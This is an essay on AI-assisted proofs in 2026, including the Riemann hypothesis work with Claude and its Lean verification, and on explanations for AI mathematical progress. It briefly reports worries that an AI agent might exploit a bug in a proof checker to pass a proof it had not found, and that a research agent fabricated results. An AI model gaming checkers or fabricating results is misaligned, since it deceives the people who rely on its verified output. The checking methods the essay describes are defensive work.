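Later research by others supports some of the results more strongly than the reviews do. The refutation of Gromov's conjecture is a group that is not sofic, meaning that permutations of a finite set cannot approximate its multiplication table arbitrarily closely. Two later papers used the same mechanism to build further examples. Another chapter concerns the difficulty of finding, even approximately, the lattice point nearest to a given point. OpenAI had shown that the task stays hard when the answer may be up to n^(1/400) times as far away as the nearest lattice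 point, where n is the dimension, and a later paper raised this factor to nearly n^(1/8). If the two papers use the same definitions, the later theorem implies OpenAI's.

Sienicki and Sienicki contributed to the reviews themselves and used generative AI in writing their audit. They warn against treating the 18 documents as the work of 18 independent reviewers. Their audit is best read as a careful list of what people had and had not checked by the end of August.

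### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers at once, too many for anyone to review as closely. Quanta Magazine counts 377 results in the release, most of them from a single prompt. Three papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code.

About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Xena blog, explains why that is not enough to call a paper verified. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. The Lean file for one paper, a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture in algebra, which dates from 1960, proves only a corollary from the fifth section. OpenAI described the files only as Lean code that goes with the papers, but readers could easily have assumed that each file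 proved its paper's main theorem. Buzzard expects the remaining proofs to pass the proper tests, but nobody had yet run those tests systematically.

Some enthusiasts wanted to respond by formalising all of mathematics as fast as possible. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcomed the ambition in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, but warned that a hasty effort would be more likely to do lasting damage than merely to waste resources.

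### The zeros of the zeta function

The most important result in the October release concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It is about the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

The sum makes sense only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but the function extends in exactly one natural way to all other complex numbers except s = 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points whose real parts lie between 0 and 1. Riemann's hypothesis is that all of these other zeros have real part 1/2, and so lie on a vertical line called the critical line.

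The zeros matter because they control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and a standard smooth estimate, the logarithmic integral, overestimates this count by 38,263. If the hypothesis holds, the estimate's error up to x never grows much faster than the square root of x, which is a million when x is a trillion. A zero with real part 0.9 would make the error repeatedly reach roughly x^0.9 as x grows.

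In August, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Claude's first 650 ideas all failed. After Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, with little human input beyond messages such as "keep going". It did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous record of 41.6%.

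Claude combined recent work by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. The new step was an inequality that gives a minimum for how many members of a family are non-zero, using two totals. In its simplest form, if a list of numbers has sum T and their squares have sum S, then at least T²/S of the numbers are non-zero. For the list 3, 3, 0, 0 this gives 36/18 = 2, the exact count. Claude applied an inequality of this kind to an expression in which zeros on the critical line contribute positively and zeros off it negatively. Two Anthropic mathematicians validated the paper, two outside experts examined it, and a Lean version passed comparator.

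Only two of the 60 copies developed the key ideas, while 30 tried and came up with nothing new. The whole search took 31 million output tokens, about one four-thousandth of what OpenAI's agents later used on Navier–Stokes. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said in Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the problem had needed a real new idea and that the paper seemed to supply one, but he saw no way to get from there to the Riemann hypothesis. Even a figure of 100% would not be enough, because infinitely many exceptions can still make up a vanishing share of the total. In the same sense, 100% of whole numbers are not perfect squares, although there are infinitely many perfect squares.

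The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the claim that the real parts of all the zeros are at most some fixed number less than 1. Until OpenAI's release in October, nobody could rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quotes Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, who says that most consequences of the full hypothesis follow from this weaker one.

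Unlike most papers in the release, this one soon had expert readers. Number theorists including Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly uses, worked through it within two weeks. Dunn found "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", though mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that Terence Tao called the result the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years and predicted that people and AI working together might prove the full hypothesis by 2050.

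On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. He had found the proof with Claude and released it as a Lean library of about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. The work took about six weeks.

### How the proof works in outline

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two standard steps. The argument starts from the difference between a weighted count of the primes up to x and its expected value. A zero to the right of the critical line would make this difference swing by much more than the square root of x.

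1. The hard estimate concerns a weighted combination of many such differences. It shows that, on stretches of numbers as far out as one likes, each running from some Y to Y^1.5, the combination never rises much above the square root of x. This part uses heavy machinery from modern number theory, including Galois representations and about √x separate constructions called theta lifts.
2. A zero to the right of the line would leave a trace in the combination. The trace has a positive coefficient, so it cannot cancel out, and it would break the bound somewhere on those stretches. There is therefore no such zero.
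3. The zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line. A zero to the left would have a partner to the right, so every zero lies on the line.

### How the Lean community checked it

Eight days before the release, Buzzard listed four questions anyone should ask about AI-written Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), was published the day after the release and answers all four.

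1. **Does the formal statement match the problem?** The proof uses a definition of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib and that specialists had vetted. It fits on two lines: for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The clause about 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at that point, while Lean assigns one to every expression.
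2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled all the files and got the same result.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** The community wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two programs, comparator and con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
4. **Could it exploit a bug in Lean?** Several checkers by different programmers, in different programming languages, accepted the proof. They worked on an inert export of it, so no malicious code in the source files could run.

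The short definition made it unusually easy to judge whether the formal statement matched the intended one. By contrast, when Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, the statement depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully, and thought the best evidence that they were right was that the proof went through.

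Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding errors in proof checkers during 2026, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit such an error instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen any agent do so unless someone asked it to. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that con-leche accepted the whole export in just over three minutes, while another independent checker took nearly 28.

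Andrew Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein each used Claude Code to run the full set of checks. The apparent circularity matters little because the checkers are ordinary programs, and anyone with the files and a large enough computer can repeat the runs.

### Why the long version explains little

Alpöge published no paper with the proof. He said that ordinary-language versions ran to more than 250,000 pages and that posting such a "travesty of 'slop'" would be inappropriate. According to Landymore (2026), *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he admitted three days later that the figure was a joke and the true length was about 60,000 pages. Some outlets were still printing the larger number in December.

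At 20 pages a day, reading 60,000 pages would take more than eight years, and reading 250,000 would take 34. A translation of Lean code is also hard to follow because the code must give a machine every step in order, and the translation presents all of those steps as equally important, whereas a mathematician writing a long proof tells readers which lemma matters most, why the obvious approach fails and which pages are routine. Alpöge himself said that he was still absorbing the mathematics.

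He also guessed, correctly, that most of the text was unnecessary. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a readable edition of 300,000 lines, less than 2% of the original, and a compact one of about 76,000. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the theorems are identical and that six checkers accepted the compact edition. Rubinstein is also writing a guide in the style of classical number theory, with help from three companies' models. The 22 November version is 265 pages long. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen statements that it does not yet prove.

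### How much Alpöge contributed

Sumner's messages in August contained no mathematics. Alpöge is an expert, and the proof came out of months of repeated work with Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, concludes that current AI could not have done it alone. That is plausible, but the only evidence is that a person was involved throughout, which doesn't show what would have happened without one. Persiflage (2026), a number theorist, is more cautious in the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*. He credits Alpöge with more skill at this kind of work than perhaps anyone else, but leaves open how much of the success came from that skill and how much from access to better models and more computation.

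As evidence about difficulty transfer, the Riemann hypothesis is less open than most problems to the suspicion that it happened to be easy for AI, because it was well known and people had already tried to prove it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who argues that people had named the hypothesis in advance as a test more often than any other problem. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035.

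### Objections about understanding and credit

On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration calling the AI companies' pursuit of famous problems "severely misaligned" with the goals of mathematics. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that mathematicians wanted understanding, that a solution was only ever a sign of it, and that a company can now produce a solution without the understanding.

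The Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, calls for transparency, disclosure and human responsibility, and reserves credit for people. The Navier–Stokes paper falls short of that standard because its title page lists OpenAI as the only author. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay by an anonymous Belgian researcher, objects that this hides where the strategy came from and who did what. In a statement, by contrast, Buckmaster credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the basic idea and says that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal.

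Brian Conrad, a number theorist, told The New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof that he did not fully understand. Persiflage disagrees, and asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away. In the past a proof could exist only if its author understood it, but that is no longer true. Persiflage compares Alpöge to someone who found a book containing the proof and took it off the shelf for others to read, but conceded after a reader objected that this understates Alpöge's part. A commenter on the post added that mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups even though no single person understands all of it. The comparison is imperfect, because people wrote that proof and each part had an author who understood it.

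The reply is more convincing as a claim about what happens after a proof is released. Experts had explained the quasi-Riemann proof within two weeks of its release, and within five days of Alpöge's announcement his proof had shrunk by more than 98%. If he had waited until he understood it, nobody else could have started that work. But as Landymore points out, the companies take credit for the discoveries and leave mathematicians to explain them.

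On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, a former student of Conrad's, that tries to prove the same theorem by a different route. Masullo had worked on it for more than a decade and said it was far from ready. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems with the draft. Persiflage gives such reports little weight, because ChatGPT often describes easily fixed errors as serious. Persiflage thinks Vakil should not have posted the draft, because it set up a contest in the press between people and machines.

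The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize for the Riemann hypothesis. Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era."

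## Rival explanations: transfer, search, known literature or harder training

When a model proves a famous conjecture, there are at least four possible explanations. Reinforcement learning on easier problems may have taught it skills that carry over to harder ones. It may have made so many attempts that a rare one succeeded and a checker identified it. It may have combined published methods. Or its developers may have trained it on problems nearly as hard as the conjecture.

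### What each explanation predicts

If skills carry over, the model should solve more hard problems after reinforcement learning than before, with the same test-time compute. It should keep that advantage even if all its training problems were much easier than the test problems.

If search explains the success, the model should do about as well before reinforcement learning, given as many attempts and the same checker. The success should also mostly disappear without a checker.

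If the model succeeded by recombining published methods, it should fail if its developers remove a few crucial papers from its training data. It should also do badly on equally hard problems that no published method comes close to solving.

If models improved because their training problems got harder, a model should never solve problems much harder than the hardest one it trained on. A copy rewarded only on easier problems should fail on the hardest problems the original solves.

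Three changes to a model's training would therefore distinguish between the explanations. The table lists each change's expected effect on the number of hard problems solved.

| Explanation | Skip reinforcement learning | Remove the closest papers from the training data | Reward only easier problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | large drop | little change | little change |
| Search | little change | little change | little change |
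| Published methods | little change | large drop | little change |
| Harder training | large drop | little change | large drop |

Real results are unlikely to fit only one of these explanations. The unit distance proof relied on known theorems about number fields, but the model had to find the right ones and combine them, and it may have learned to do that on easier problems. AlphaProof's test-time training combined transfer with harder training, since each variant it proved became practice for the next.

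### Training on easy mathematics and testing on hard

In 2024, Sun and colleagues trained models without worked solutions to the two hardest of five levels of competition problems, and performance fell only slightly. A model with 34 billion parameters solved 32.2% of the test problems, compared with 35.4% for a copy trained on solutions at every level.

Sun and colleagues' main finding was that evaluators, models trained to judge the steps of a solution, were still good at picking out correct solutions to harder problems when trained only on levels 1 to 3. The evaluators helped more on the harder problems than on the easy ones. The researchers concluded that the ability to judge solutions carries over to harder problems better than the ability to write them.

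They then used an evaluator's judgments as rewards to train a smaller model on the hard problems without human answers. Its overall accuracy rose from 28.8% to 34.0%, slightly above the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on all five levels. But almost all the improvement was on the easy levels, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On levels 4 and 5 it rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, or three more problems out of 262.

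*OMEGA* (2025) separates three ways a problem can be harder. Its problems come from 40 templates, so a program can generate as many as needed at a chosen level of complexity.

- **A larger instance of the same task.** The model trains on counting the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon, and the test uses a 12-sided polygon.
- **A new combination of skills.** The model learns to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and, separately, to factorise polynomials. The test asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.
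- **A new strategy.** The model learns to count words made from a limited supply of letters by going through the cases. In the test, it has to count the words of length n when there are n − 1 copies of each of three letters. Going through the cases becomes hopeless as n grows, but only the three words that repeat a single letter are impossible, so the answer is 3^n − 3.

A model with 7 billion parameters was trained by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems. When these came from complexity levels 1 and 2, the results on level 3 depended heavily on the subject. On logic puzzles, where the model started at about 30%, accuracy rose by 61 points at the trained levels and by 53 points at level 3. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. On greatest common divisors, accuracy at level 3 rose only from 6% to 10%. At level 5 it stayed at 3%, even when the training included levels 1 to 4.

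Training mostly brought little improvement on problems that combined skills in new ways. It raised the model's accuracy on one polygon task from 13% to roughly 80%, but did not improve it on problems that combined divisors with polynomial roots. The largest gain for any pair of skills was 15 points. Accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy barely improved, and sometimes fell. On one set of matrix problems of this kind, the model solved 70% before training and about 40% after, probably because training had strengthened the familiar method.

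*OMEGA* also tested the search explanation on four leading models from early 2025. With up to 32 attempts per problem, they solved nearly all the simple letter-counting problems, but none at level 6. A short program can solve one of those level 6 problems with only 36 intermediate results. More attempts help only if each one has some chance of success, and for those models that chance seems to have been zero or close to it.

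### Practice at combining skills

Later studies suggest why *OMEGA*'s models combined skills so badly. They had practised each skill separately and never had to put two together.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) isolates this effect with chains of simple operations, in which each operation's output is the next one's input. A model that had only imitated examples solved 4.8% of unfamiliar chains. Reinforcement learning on single operations raised this to 14.8%, and reinforcement learning on chains raised it to 42.6%. Models trained only on chains of three operations kept much of their accuracy on longer chains, up to eight. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with tasks on data structures, where models trained on problems of length 5 to 10 were tested on problems of length up to 30.

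*Composition-RL* (2026) trains models on pairs of existing mathematics problems, which a program links so that the model needs the answer to one before it can solve the other. This improved accuracy on chains of three problems, which the training did not include. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 69% on these chains after training on pairs, compared with 40% after ordinary training. For the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58% respectively.

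Transfer also depends on how the parts of a solution fit together. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained a model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model then solved puzzles with more numbers and puzzles whose solutions had an unfamiliar structure. It learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before nested ones such as a + (b × (c − d)), which remained difficult for it.

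In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learned to write programs that simulate objects bouncing in a box. Before training, it almost never succeeded on tests that combined two features, such as a box that both rotates and moves. After training on the features separately, it succeeded 60% to 70% of the time. *RL Grokking Recipe* attributes the contrast with *OMEGA* to the task, since a programmer can merge two pieces of a simulation without inventing a new step of reasoning. On new kinds of motion, such as perfectly periodic paths, the model's success rate stayed near zero.

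These experiments support transfer to larger instances and, with the right practice, to new combinations. They give little evidence of transfer to problems that require a new idea. The refutation of the unit distance conjecture looks more like a new combination than a new idea, so transfer is a more plausible explanation for it than the problem's age suggests. But the experiments used small models and artificial tasks, and a much larger model trained on millions of varied problems may behave differently.

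### How hard the training problems were

Developers have published more about how they select training problems than about how hard the problems are. DeepMind, Nvidia and DeepSeek have explained where their problems came from or how they chose them, but OpenAI has not done so for the models behind its best-known results. Jiang and colleagues add that reasoning models differ in how they control for contamination, so their scores are not directly comparable.

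The rules for selecting training problems favour the harder-training explanation. If a developer keeps only problems that the model sometimes solves, the problems get harder as the model improves, but they are never far beyond its current ability, as measured by its success rate. This kind of training also gives developers a reason to use harder problems, because a model eventually has nothing left to learn from easy ones.

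Developers can also make problems harder or easier to suit the model. *Composition-RL* makes harder ones by linking existing problems, and AlphaProof's language model wrote easier variants of contest problems. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a training method that gives the model part of the solution when a problem would otherwise be too hard for it to earn a reward. A problem's original rating then no longer shows how hard it was for the model in training.

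The order of the training problems matters too. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares training on an even mixture of difficulties with schedules that move gradually from easy to hard. On Countdown puzzles outside the training range, the model solved 0.1% before training, 9.2% after training on the even mixture and 19.2% after training on the best schedule. The difference was smaller on mathematics problems, with 25.7% solved after the even mixture and 28.6% after the best schedule. Some schedules did worse than the even mixture.

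Training on harder problems does not always help. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters that trained on levels 1 to 3 solved 14.9% of level 5 problems, while a copy that trained on all five levels solved 12.5%. Problems that a small model almost never solves mostly add noise to its training.

The harder-training explanation also faces a shortage of suitable training problems as hard as the most famous results. Some proven theorems are as deep as the Riemann hypothesis, but a model that has read their published proofs may be remembering rather than solving. Developers need very hard problems that are new and checkable, and people can write only a limited number. Training on open problems would avoid this shortage, but a model would earn full rewards only for those it solved.

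### Results that someone could check

Every success covered so far ended in something a person or program could check: a number, a score, a Lean proof or an argument referees could read. Search and reinforcement learning depend on such checks, so these successes are little evidence of whether the same methods would help with work that has no clear test, such as choosing a worthwhile question or a good definition.

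In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They accept that models have improved rapidly at verifiable tasks. But they worry that many forecasts of explosive progress assume AI will automate AI research, while most tests of that ability use tasks where success is easy to verify.

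Their main evidence is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), an experiment in which AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. The papers' authors graded the results and rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had poor judgment about what was worth publishing, responded unimaginatively when a design failed, and were bad at abandoning dead ends.

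Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a reprint of a Nature news report, says the system used Claude Opus 4.8. One question asked for a way to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other for a fault detector for a type of neural network. The authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 points out of 6. The system ran hundreds of experiments and caught some of its own fabrications, but it settled on hypotheses too early and left much of its time and computing budget unused. Some researchers told Nature that a scaffold with tighter controls would fix part of the problem.

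Two papers by one system are weak evidence, and the graders may have favoured their own approach to the question. The evidence for "growing" is even weaker, because showing growth requires a series of open-ended tests over time, and Kapoor and colleagues have only begun one. They plan to repeat the evaluation with newer models and better scaffolds.

### Patel's change of mind

Three days after that essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same progress. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, having previously thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. Mathematics was a major reason for the change. Two years earlier, Patel had asked Anthropic's chief executive why language models, with their knowledge of so many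 fields, weren't connecting ideas to make discoveries. By November 2026 they were doing so in mathematics on a large scale.

Patel accepts that AI has progressed most in the parts of mathematics that are easiest to verify, and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" or open new fields. But the same evidence shows that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. Patel also thinks the ability matters less in AI research. Mathematicians value a proof partly for the theory that comes with it, whereas an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new training recipe works, and can find out by trying it. Persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields might therefore be more useful there than in mathematics.

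Cindy Wu objects that the hard part is turning a vague goal into a measure that a system can't exploit. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replies that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematics problems it solves. Patel also argues that improvements found on narrow measures tend to spread. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming.

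That history is the best part of the argument, but people found those methods that generalised, so it doesn't show that an AI system would recognise one. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a more directly relevant test by Epoch AI, in which agents tried to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. Improvement was measurable, and the agents spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments. Their best attempts reached 15% of the human technique's gain.

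So a measurable goal may not be enough. AI research also differs from mathematics in how much computing each check takes. Lean can test a short proof in seconds, which lets a system fail thousands of times, while testing a training method means training a model. If the computing needed for checks is the main obstacle, cheaper computing would help with AI research but not with choosing good questions. The agents' poor judgment in the two-paper experiment suggests that it is not the only obstacle.

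### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A developer could test the four explanations on mathematics by starting from one model that has not yet had reinforcement learning.

1. Measure how hard each problem is for this model, with many attempts and a reliable checker. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) sorts problems by the number of successes in 12 attempts, but discards those with none, which are the ones this experiment most needs. Twelve attempts are also too few to show that a problem is out of the model's reach.
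2. Make three copies. One gets no reinforcement learning, one trains only on problems below a fixed difficulty, and one trains for as long on problems of every difficulty. The cutoff has to use the difficulty measured at the start.
3. Test all three on new, much harder problems, and record how many each solves after one attempt, ten attempts, a hundred and so on. If search is the explanation, the copy without reinforcement learning should do about as well as the others. If transfer is, the copy with the cutoff should clearly beat it. If harder training is, only the copy that trained on every difficulty should do well.
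4. Repeat the test with a model that has never seen the papers closest to each problem.

The last step is by far the most expensive, because the developer would have to train a new model from scratch on filtered text. One alternative is to use a model whose training data stops at an early date. Patel's list of measures includes an extreme version: how quickly an AI that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. A cheaper but weaker substitute is to have specialists rate, before the test, how close each problem is to published work. First Proof's systems generally did best on problems that resembled published results, which hints at what such ratings would show.

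Nobody has published the whole experiment for a model that can solve Olympiad or research problems. *OMEGA* comes closest. It limits the difficulty of the training problems, compares models before and after training, and tests them on three kinds of harder problems. But it used models with 7 billion parameters for reinforcement learning and did not control the text they had already been trained on. The large developers have the models and computing power to carry out the first three steps, and they could publish the results without revealing their training problems.
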